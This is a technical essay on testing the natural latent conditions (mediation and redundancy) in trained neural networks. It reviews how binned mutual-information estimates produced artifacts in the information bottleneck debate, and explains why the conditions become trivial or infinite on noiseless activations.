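# Measuring natural latent conditions in trained networks without estimation artifacts

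## What natural latents are and which quantities a test must measure

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common, and that an observer can read off from any one part. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Once an observer knows the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one chunk of the gas doesn't help them guess the state of a distant chunk any better, and a thermometer in either chunk gives the same reading. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea while trying to explain why different minds so often end up with the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which presents the current version of the theory, proves that any set of variables that explains what the parts share must contain the natural latent.

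If that holds for both people and neural networks, it gives a way to match what a network represents with what a person means by a word. Testing whether it holds in a real network requires measuring a few quantities, all computed from entropies.

### The information quantities

*A visual guide to natural latents* gives a small example that is enough to introduce all of these quantities. Two variables, X1 and X2, each take a whole number from 1 to 10. Each variable is equally likely to take any of the ten values, but both always fall in the same half, either 1 to 5 or 6 to 10. Within a half, every pair of values is equally likely.

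Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For X1 it is log2 10, about 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(X1|X2) is the average uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known. Here five values remain, so it is log2 5, about 2.32 bits. The mutual information I(X1;X2) is the difference between H(X1) and H(X1|X2), so seeing either variable removes exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the other.

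Conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable Λ. Let Λ be the half in which the numbers fall. If someone knows that both numbers are in the lower half, learning that X1 is 2 doesn't help them guess X2, so I(X1;X2|Λ) is zero.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q), measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of P/Q, and it is zero only when the two agree. In the example, the true distribution puts probability 1/50 on each of the fifty possible pairs. A model that treated X1 and X2 as independent would put 1/100 on each of a hundred pairs. The ratio P/Q is 2 for every possible pair, so the divergence is 1 bit. This equals the mutual information between X1 and X2, which is defined as the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the independent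 one.

### Mediation and redundancy

The parts of the system are two or more observables, X1, X2, and so on. A latent Λ is another variable, proposed to explain what the observables share. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post from June 2024, any rule that gives a distribution for Λ from the values of the observables defines a latent. A latent therefore need not be hidden, and can be, for example, a temperature or a direction in a network's activations.

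Wentworth and Lorell put two conditions on a latent. The first is mediation: the observables must be independent given Λ,

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ].

Their example is a die of unknown bias. Earlier rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they carry evidence about the bias, and for someone who knows the bias the rolls are independent. Real cases satisfy this only roughly, so the definition allows an error ε. Mediation holds to within ε when

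ε ≥ D( P[Λ, X1, X2] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ] ).

For two observables, P[Λ] cancels from the ratio inside the logarithm. The mediation error is therefore the average of log(P[X1, X2 | Λ] / (P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ])), which is the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ).

The second condition, redundancy, requires each observable alone to determine the latent, so there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). For instance, several small patches from a photograph of a bicycle each reveal the bicycle's colour. In the approximate case, the deterministic redundancy error H(Λ|Xi), which is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xi, must be at most ε bits for every observable Xi.

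Wentworth and Lorell mostly work with diagrams, and they draw redundancy as Λ ← Xi → Λ, with the same variable at both ends. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post from July 2024, suggests treating the two ends as separate variables that always have equal values. The diagram then claims that the two copies are independent given Xi, which is possible only if Xi leaves no uncertainty about Λ. The true distribution has probability only where the copies agree, and there it equals P[Xi] · P[Λ|Xi]. The diagram's factorization assigns P[Xi] · P[Λ|Xi] · P[Λ|Xi] to the same point. The ratio of the first to the second is 1/P[Λ|Xi], and the diagram's error is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, which equals H(Λ|Xi).

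A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, exactly if the errors are zero and approximately if they are small. In the example with the numbers from 1 to 10, the half is an exact natural latent. Suppose instead that X2 lands in the wrong half 5 percent of the time, and take Λ to be the half that contains X1. Mediation still holds exactly, and X1 still determines Λ, but X2 now leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about Λ, which has only 1 bit of entropy. Even if X2 landed in the wrong half only 1 percent of the time, 0.08 bits of uncertainty would remain.

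Many systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity f1(X1) always equals f2(X2) and the observables are independent given its value. In a table of joint probabilities, this looks like separate blocks, with independence inside each block. Interesting real cases are nearly always approximate, so a yes-or-no test would nearly always return no. A test on a network therefore has to report the sizes of the errors.

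### Latents with noise of their own

An earlier draft of *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, March 2025) used a weaker form of redundancy. It required only that dropping any one observable lose no information about the latent, rather than that an observable determine the latent. For two observables, this means that X2 adds no information about Λ once X1 is known, and vice versa. The corresponding errors, I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), are called the stochastic redundancy errors. A latent that passes with these in place of the entropies is a stochastic natural latent.

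The two versions come apart when a latent contains randomness of its own. Take any natural latent and append the result of a coin flip that has nothing to do with the system. Neither observable gives any information about the coin, so dropping one of them loses none. The stochastic errors stay at zero, and so does the mediation error. The deterministic error rises by a full bit, because nobody can work out the coin flip from X1. In general

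H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2),

so the deterministic error is the stochastic error plus whatever uncertainty about Λ would survive a look at both observables. It can never be the smaller of the two.

The table gives all the errors, in bits, for several latents in the original example, where the two numbers always fall in the same half. In each pair of figures, the first is for an observer who has seen X1 and the second is for one who has seen X2.

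| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors | Stochastic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The half plus an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 2.32 | 0 and 2.32 |
| The pair (X1, X2) | 0 | 2.32 and 2.32 | 2.32 and 2.32 |

A test must measure both mediation and redundancy on the same latent, because a trivial latent can satisfy either condition alone. For example, a constant latent satisfies redundancy perfectly, and a latent that copies an observable satisfies mediation perfectly.

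A reader's comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, gives a more everyday example of a stochastic latent: the temperature of a bathroom. Depending on the temperature, the mirror may fog over and the bather may have goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror adds no information about the skin. Given the mirror, the skin adds almost no information about the temperature, provided that both change at about the same point. Someone who has seen both can tell only which side of the fogging point the temperature is on, and that coarser variable is a deterministic natural latent. Whether approximate stochastic latents always have such a deterministic partner is harder to establish. The post's original proof failed, and a new one replaced it in August 2026.

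One practical advantage of the stochastic version is that its three errors all have the same form, a conditional mutual information between two of the variables given the third. The post therefore recommends a simple search of a dataset for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. However, the stochastic version gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose X1 is a fair bit A and X2 is independent of it. An independent fair coin N then trivially mediates between them. Let a second latent be 0 when N and A agree and 1 when they differ. On its own, this second latent is independent of both observables, so it passes stochastic redundancy. But someone who knows N can use it to work out A, which N alone does not reveal. To exclude such cases, the March version also had to assume that the two latents are independent given the observables. The post announcing the September paper, also titled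 *Natural Latents*, calls the resulting caveat ugly and confusing, and gives it as the main reason for rewriting the theory around deterministic latents.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. Suppose that Λ mediates between them and that Λ′ is redundant, meaning that each observable determines it. Then Λ determines Λ′. In the approximate case, with mediation error ε_med and a redundancy error of at most ε_red for each of two observables,

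H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Intuitively, Λ is the only channel between X1 and X2. Any information found in both must therefore have passed through Λ, so anyone who knows Λ also knows that information.

With two observables the proof takes two steps. Start with someone who knows Λ and is unsure about Λ′, and show them X1. Some of their uncertainty goes, an amount I(X1;Λ′|Λ), and what remains cannot exceed H(Λ′|X1):

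H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1).

The second step bounds the amount that went. X2 nearly determines Λ′. So anything X1 reveals about Λ′, beyond what Λ reveals, is nearly all something it reveals about X2, and mediation limits that:

I(X1;Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X2).

Adding the two lines gives the bound, which is the mediation error plus one redundancy error for each observable. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives the same bound with diagrams. It attaches one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2, adding one redundancy error for each copy, and then removes the observables from the diagram.

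A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling, or nearly so when the errors are small.

Wentworth and Lorell derive a result about translation from this. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the world but make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Under these assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X1 or X2 itself as his latent, since a copy of either observable mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function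 of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### Two batches of coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The observables X1 and X2 are the two batches. The mediator Λ is the bias, and the mediation error is exactly zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

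The first batch fixes its own median, so H(Λ′|X1) is zero. The second batch predicts it imperfectly. If 700 of the second thousand flips were heads, the first batch almost certainly had a majority of heads too, but if 505 were, the first batch's majority is uncertain. Only the number of heads in each batch matters, and summing over the 1,001 × 1,001 cases gives H(Λ′|X2) = 0.058 bits. This agrees with a rough estimate. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so the median is in doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is about 0.06, and the entropy in that region is at most 1 bit.

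With ε_med = 0 and ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that 0.058 bits is also a valid bound. The two-step proof above gives this tighter bound directly, because it counts the redundancy errors separately and one of them is zero. Under a normal approximation to the flips, the actual value of this uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The theorem's bound is nearly three times that, in a case where every distribution is available in closed form.

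The median is redundant here, but it is not a natural latent because it is a poor mediator. Someone who knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads can still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact count in the first.

### More than two observables

A network has many neurons and token positions, and a test's result can depend on how the tester divides them into observables. If each of a thousand die rolls is a separate observable, no single one reveals the die's bias. Grouping the rolls into two observables, the first 500 and the last 500, makes each observable reveal the bias fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

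A latent's redundancy error can depend heavily on which redundancy condition is tested. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives an example with 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, where the noise is half as large as the quantity's own spread. The latent is the quantity itself, and its mediation error is zero up to rounding. Its redundancy error is 0.03 bits under weak redundancy, which requires any 23 of the measurements to give the same information about the quantity as all 24. The error rises to 2.14 bits under strong redundancy, which requires any single measurement to give that information. A tester who reported only the weak redundancy error would therefore call the quantity a natural latent, even though the strong redundancy error rules that out.

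### Why look for them in networks

The hope behind natural latents is that concepts translate between minds. Wentworth and Lorell start from a worry they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internals. In practice, translation still seems to work. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings, and today's networks appear to contain much that people can interpret. But researchers have lacked a condition under which concepts match for reasons other than luck.

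*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post from May 2024, applies the theorem to a neural network. Alice models a sequence of numbers as rolls of a biased die. A network learns to predict the same numbers equally well, but its internals are messy. If an interpretability researcher finds activation vectors that approximately mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those vectors must encode the bias of the die, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher finds activations that can be predicted from either hundred alone, the bias must contain nearly all the information in those activations. Activations with both properties are, up to relabelling, what Alice calls the bias. The researcher would then have matched something inside the network to something in a person's model of the world, which the post describes as the hard and valuable part of interpretability.

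Natural latents matter for safety because people's goals refer to their own concepts. In an example from *A visual guide to natural latents*, someone who asks an AI to maximize the number of tulips needs it to share their concept of a tulip.

Researchers can test for natural latents without computing them from scratch. When a reader of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how to find them in Llama, Meta's language model, Wentworth replied that he expected people would typically find an internal signal first, by any method, and then check whether it satisfies the conditions over some choice of variables. Since the search can use any method, only the check can establish that the signal is a natural latent.

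The same reader asked whether he had a statistical or a mechanistic check in mind. A statistical check would sample many data points, record the activations and run tests of independence. A mechanistic check would argue from the structure of the model itself. The reader could see how to do this for a Bayes net, where the factorization can be inspected, but not for something like Llama. The statistical check looked easier, but the reader suspected that robustness against adversarial inputs would need a mechanistic one. The answer was that this was "a big open question". A statistical check has to estimate I(X1;X2|Λ) and H(Λ|Xi) from a finite sample of recorded activations, and such estimates had already misled researchers in the dispute over the information bottleneck.

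## How binned estimates misled studies of the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a method for summarizing one variable, X, while keeping what it reveals about another variable, Y. Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced it in 1999, and in 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed it as a theory of deep learning. In that theory X is a network's input, Y is the correct label, and the summary T is the full set of activations in one layer. A good summary has a high I(T;Y) and a low I(X;T), so the method minimizes

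I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y),

where the number β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth.

These quantities are closely related to the natural latent conditions. The network computes T from X, so I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T). The last term is the mediation error of T when X and Y are the observables, and it shrinks as the layer's information about the label grows. The ideal summary keeps all of X's information about Y and is a function of every other summary that does so, much as a natural latent is a function of every other mediator.

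The theory's central claim is that a layer goes through two phases during training. It first gains information about the label in a short fitting phase, then loses information about the input in a much longer compression phase, while keeping what it needs to predict the label. A network that discards irrelevant detail can't memorize its training examples, so compression would explain why large networks generalize to inputs outside their training data.

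### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the claim on a network small enough to study exhaustively. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely. The pattern almost completely determined a yes-or-no label, so I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits. The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. All but the last used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples.

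To measure information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin number. The state of a layer became a list of bin numbers, one per neuron, and they counted how often each list occurred across all 4,096 input patterns. Since the input determines the list, the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists, H(Bin(T)). It is 12 bits if every pattern produces a different list, and 1 bit if half the patterns produce one list and half another. The count covered every possible input, so any error in the estimate came from the bins, not from sampling.

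Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on 85 percent of the patterns. They plotted each layer's information about the input, I(X;T), against its information about the label, I(T;Y), as training went on, in a plot called an information plane. In the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers' information about the label rose. Over the following thousands of epochs, their information about the input fell, fastest in the layers nearest the output. This fall, called compression, began at about the time that random variation between batches started to outweigh the average direction of the weight updates, around epoch 350. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the resulting random drift of the weights causes compression, and that compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

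They knew that noise mattered. Mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations of a variable, so, as they pointed out, it doesn't indicate how complex a deterministic function is. To fix this, they treated the function as slightly random. But the networks in the experiment added no noise to their hidden activations, and only the binning made the activations coarser.

### Other activation functions, and generalization without compression

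In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and used 100 bins that reached up to the largest activation. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and under two estimators that don't use bins.

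A model with a single hidden neuron explains the difference. The input X has a standard normal distribution, and the neuron's activation is tanh(wX), where w is its weight. With 30 equal bins, the estimate can be calculated exactly, and the table lists it for four values of w.

| Weight w | Inputs that land in the first or last bin | Binned estimate of I(X;T), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 |
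| 1 | 9% | 4.88 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 |

With a small weight, the activations cluster near zero and occupy only a few bins. A larger weight spreads them over all 30. A very large weight pushes nearly all of them to one end or the other, and the estimate falls towards 1 bit. Weights typically start small and grow during training, so the estimate for a tanh neuron rises and then falls. The neuron loses no information about X during this fall, because tanh is invertible and X can be calculated from the weight and the exact activation. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so as its weight grows, the positive activations spread over more and more bins of fixed width and the estimate only rises.

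Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression is linked to generalization. They used linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly by assuming a fixed amount of Gaussian noise on the activations. One network generalized well and another, with as many training examples as inputs, overfitted badly, but neither compressed. A tanh network trained on only 30 percent of the patterns compressed but still overfitted. Compression did not require random drift either. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which leaves no randomness between batches.

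The original intuition was partly right. In a linear network with 100 inputs, 70 of them irrelevant to the task, the layer's information about those 70 rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the labels, and the layer's total information about the input didn't fall.

Comparisons between networks are also a problem. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different estimates of I(X;T). For example, doubling the weights into a hidden neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. If the neuron's activation has variance 3 and the assumed noise has variance 1, the information is ½·log2(1 + 3), or 1 bit. Doubling the incoming weights raises the variance to 12 and the information to 1.85 bits. The assumed noise stays the same size while the activations grow, so the estimate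 depends on a scale that doesn't affect the network's output.

### Why the true information could not have fallen

The original tanh network was noiseless, so each input produced exactly one set of activations. The value of I(X;T) in such a network depends on whether the inputs are continuous or come from a finite set.

If the inputs are continuous, an exact activation determines the input to unlimited precision, and each further decimal digit adds 3.3 bits. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved that, for such inputs, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU that also lets through a fraction of each negative number). They concluded that a finite estimate in this setting reflects the estimator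 and the dataset more than the information itself.

When the inputs come from a finite list, like the 4,096 patterns, and the activation function is strictly increasing, like tanh, two different inputs practically never produce exactly the same activations. The activations therefore identify the input, however close together they lie, and I(X;T) equals H(X). For the 4,096 patterns, this is 12 bits in every layer, before, during and after training. Since the true value was constant, the rise and fall in the binned estimate were estimation artifacts.

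The argument has two exceptions. Ordinary ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, so it can merge inputs, and its true information can be finite and can change. But Amjad and Geiger show that with finitely many inputs, it changes only in jumps, when inputs start or stop sharing an activation. Computers also store activations with limited precision, so the outputs of strongly saturated tanh neurons can round to the same number. Neither exception justifies an estimate that used only 30 bins per neuron.

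Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) exposed the artifact in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by recomputing the binned curves for the 2017 network with different bin sizes. Narrower bins bring the estimate closer to the true value, so they should have made a real loss of information clearer. Instead, the curves flattened and converged on 12 bits (ln 4096, or about 8.3 nats).

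Goldfeld and colleagues credit Amjad and Geiger, and Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues, with noticing earlier that the information is infinite or constant. Kolchinsky's group also raised a caveat about the theory's ideal trade-off between compression and prediction. If the input fully determines the label, a summary can reach any point on the optimal curve by containing the label with probability p and otherwise being blank. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are then p·H(Y). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that trained layers end up very close to the optimal curve, in a task where the input nearly determined the label. Since such randomly blanked copies of the label also lie on that curve, being close to it is weak evidence that a layer has learned an interesting summary.

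### What the binned curves tracked

The binned estimate falls when the activations for many inputs lie close together, because those inputs then share a few bins. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the curves tracked a real change in the network, called clustering, in which the activations for inputs with the same label move closer together during training.

Binned estimates of the same activations can reflect different amounts of clustering, depending on the width of the bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) gives an example with 512 inputs in four equally common classes, each of which forms a tight cluster. Bins that are wider than a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters give an estimate of 2 bits. Very wide bins put all the inputs together and give 0 bits, while very narrow bins separate all the inputs and give 9 bits.

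To check that clustering happens, Goldfeld and colleagues measured distances between activations directly. They used versions of the 2017 network with a little noise in every neuron, which makes I(X;T) finite. I(X;T) rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered. Constraining the weights to keep neurons from saturating removed both the clustering and the compression, and test accuracy was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent without the constraint. This is further evidence that networks don't need compression to generalize.

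In the same experiments, a noisy linear version of the network did compress, which contradicted Saxe and colleagues on that point. It compressed because it projected its inputs into fewer dimensions and formed clusters there. Saturation is therefore one of several causes of compression.

Binning can fail even as a measure of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in a noiseless convolutional network for MNIST, but the estimate stayed near ln 10,000 in every layer throughout training. The layers had so many neurons that almost every one of the 10,000 test images produced its own list of bin numbers. The estimate therefore missed the clustering in the later layers, where distances between activations showed that images of the same digit had moved together.

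### Adaptive bins

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) made the best defence of the compression phase in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. They objected to how Saxe and colleagues had binned the activations of ReLU networks. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers this full range, nearly all the activations of a layer with smaller values fall into the lowest bin, and changes among them don't affect the estimate.

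They instead used adaptive binning, placing the bin edges for each layer at each epoch so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They also adapted a noise-based estimator by scaling the assumed noise to the layer's largest activation, and it gave very similar results. With these methods they found compression on average in networks with ELU, Swish and centered softplus, three activation functions that don't saturate at both ends. ReLU networks varied with their starting weights. Some compressed and then fitted, some only fitted, and some did neither, so the average over 50 networks showed no clear phase. When they added a penalty on large weights, the ReLU networks compressed strongly and stopped overfitting.

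Adaptive bins solve the problem of scale, because multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number moves the bin edges with them and leaves the estimate unchanged. But the estimate is also unchanged by any other increasing function applied to every activation, including the saturation that produced the original finding. In the one-neuron model, 30 equally filled bins give log2 30, or 4.91 bits, at every weight in the table, while equal-width bins give estimates from 4.88 down to 1.15 bits. The true information is infinite at all of these weights. The two methods measure different geometric features of the same activations, and neither approximates I(X;T). Geiger adds that bins whose edges move at every epoch make a trend over training particularly hard to interpret.

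Chelombiev and colleagues thus showed that geometric compression is not limited to tanh. But their results gave little support to the theory's link between compression and generalization. The two correlated significantly only in the final layer, not in the hidden layers. Geiger considers the final-layer correlation unsurprising, because a network whose predictions become more confident produces fewer distinct output patterns.

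Geiger's review covered twenty studies and found that compression was less common than the first reports suggested, with better evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization than for one. Many of the apparent contradictions came from comparing different estimators, which measure different things but were plotted with the same axis labels. Some of the estimates were impossible as measures of information. A later layer can't have more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, but in one network a 12-neuron layer had a higher binned estimate than the 2-neuron layer before it, because 12 neurons have more combinations of bins. Another network classified nearly 97 percent of MNIST digits correctly but had an estimated 1 bit of information about the label in its last layer. Accuracy that high among ten equally common digits requires about 3 bits.

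### Where the dispute stands

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teach the critics' main point, that finite values in an information plane generally require an extra choice, such as bins or injected noise. But *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats the training of language models as lossy compression, still cites the 2017 experiment as confirmation of the two phases. It also says the experiment used MNIST, although the information planes came from the 4,096 patterns.

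Some researchers accept the criticism and look for a better quantity. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace I(X;T) with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. They tested five activation functions. The standard measure showed compression only for tanh, while theirs showed it for all five. They still estimate information with bins, arguing that they need relative trends, not exact values. The 2017 result undermines that defence, because the trend itself vanished as the bins shrank. Their result for the standard measure also conflicts with the adaptive estimates for Swish. The two studies differ in more than their bins, but the conflict shows that a statement like "Swish networks compress" means little without a description of the estimator.

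The cleanest way to return to the original question is to study networks in which the information is finite. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1, so they needed no bins. A plug-in estimate can still mislead when a layer has far more possible states than the sample has examples, because nearly every example then gets its own state and the estimate stays near the logarithm of the sample size. They therefore concentrated on layers of at most ten neurons.

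Compression was real and common in these networks. In a large majority of experiments, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25 percent below its peak. But the peak came at the first epoch, without the initial rise seen in binned tanh networks. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that small starting weights caused that rise by leaving most bins empty, as in the first row of the table above.

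They also compared compression with accuracy in 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. In 12 of them, keeping less information about the input was associated with significantly lower accuracy, though two of those layers were too wide for reliable estimates. In 4 combinations, less information was associated with higher accuracy, and in 3 there was no significant relation. A layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant information or by failing to learn the task, and I(X;T) alone doesn't distinguish the two.

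Other researchers have stopped using Shannon information for this purpose. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure the share of the variance in a layer's input that a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. Larger decoders often reconstructed more, so they treat each value as a lower bound. Their main comparison, whether a trained layer or a random one preserves more of its input, depended less on the decoder. The answer was the same with the simplest and largest decoders in 18 of 20 cases.

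### A rule for measured quantities

The dispute suggests three conditions to check before reading anything into an information quantity measured on a network.

1. The true quantity must be finite. A researcher can usually settle this on paper, from the type of input, the activation function and any noise in the network.
2. It must depend on the weights. If the true value is the same for a trained network and a randomly initialized one, it can't show what training has done.
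3. The estimate must settle as the estimator is refined. This means repeating the measurement with narrower bins and larger samples, and checking that both the value and the trend persist.

In a noiseless tanh network with continuous inputs, I(X;T) is infinite, so it fails the first condition. With the 4,096 patterns it is finite but fails the second, because it is 12 bits for practically any weights. The binned estimate is finite and depends on the weights, but as the bins narrow it settles only at 12 bits, where the compression phase has disappeared. A researcher may still define the quantity of interest as H(Bin(T)) at one stated bin width and use it to measure clustering, but then needs to justify that width, and the conclusion applies only there.

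The label information also fails the second condition. A layer that identifies each of the 4,096 patterns retains all 0.99 bits of information about the label, so its true mediation error between input and label is zero even before training.

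## Why the conditions become trivial or infinite on noiseless activations

To test the natural latent conditions on a network, a researcher has to choose which variables to treat as observables and which as latents. In a noiseless network, this choice can determine the result before they measure anything.

### Choosing the observables and the latent

One option is to use parts of the input as the observables and an activation as the latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses this arrangement, with two stretches of a number sequence as the observables. It fits the translation theorem, which assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the observables, because a person and a language model can both predict text.

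The observables can instead come from inside the network, such as the activations at two token positions, in two layers, or in two networks that receive the same input. The latent is then usually a feature or a label, such as the digit shown in an image. The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell assumes that the two minds agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2, but people have no expectations about the activations in a particular layer. A test of this kind could therefore show that two layers or two networks have something in common, but the theorem wouldn't connect what they share to a human concept.

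Some choices of variables and latent satisfy the mediation condition trivially. In a plain feedforward network, each layer depends only on the layer before it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes such layers as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable affects later ones only through the next in line. Let X1 be the first layer, Λ the second, and X2 the third. The second layer determines the third exactly, so the first provides no further information about the third, and the mediation error is zero. This holds whether the weights are trained or random, so finding that a layer mediates between its neighbours is not evidence of learning.

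Adding the redundancy condition may not help. The first layer determines the second. If the inputs come from a finite list and no two produce the same third-layer activations, the third layer determines the input, and therefore the second layer too. The second layer is then an exact natural latent over the first and third layers, again with practically any weights.

### An activation that identifies the input

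Suppose the input is twelve independent fair binary digits, which gives the same 4,096 patterns as in the 2017 bottleneck experiment. Let X1 be the first six digits, X2 the last six, and Λ an activation vector that differs for every pattern. Anyone who knows Λ knows both halves, so neither half can add anything about the other:

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ H(X1|Λ) = 0.

Each pair (X1, X2) gives a different activation vector, so the vector is in effect a copy of the pair. Knowing only X1 leaves the other six digits unknown, so H(Λ|X1) is 6 bits, and H(Λ|X2) is 6 bits for the same reason. The stochastic redundancy errors are also 6 bits, because X1 and X2 together leave no uncertainty about Λ.

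These values hold for almost all weights, meaning that weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. This is true even for a layer with one tanh neuron. The neuron gives two patterns the same activation only if their weighted sums are equal, which requires some of the weights, each with a plus or minus sign, to add up to exactly zero. With twelve weights there are 265,720 such equations. Random weights satisfy any of them with probability zero, and trained weights could change the result only if they satisfied one exactly.

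If the halves of the input are correlated, the mediation error is still zero, and the redundancy errors become H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2). Both entropies depend only on the data distribution, not on the network's weights.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard decoder-only transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different activation vector at its last token. If the network's components are smooth, as the GELU activation function is, the squared distance between the vectors for two given prompts is an analytic function of the parameters. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters for which the two vectors differ. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability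 one. Gradient descent can't turn a region of parameters with positive volume into one with none, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at all positions in one layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. Coarsely rounding the activations or giving two tokens identical embeddings can still cause collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's output probabilities, with the caveat that real models store numbers at finite precision.

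Let X1 and X2 be the two halves of a prompt, and let Λ be the activation vector at the last token. The mediation error is zero, and H(Λ|X1) is the uncertainty about the second half given the first. Both values would be the same for a randomly initialized model.

The same problem arises for a single direction in the activations. Two distinct vectors have the same projection onto a direction only if that direction is exactly perpendicular to their difference. For a finite set of vectors, almost no direction is perpendicular to any of these differences. A linear probe, which researchers use to detect a feature, computes a weighted sum of activations, so its exact output also identifies the prompt. A proposed "sentiment direction" would therefore have the same errors as the whole vector, whether or not it had anything to do with sentiment.

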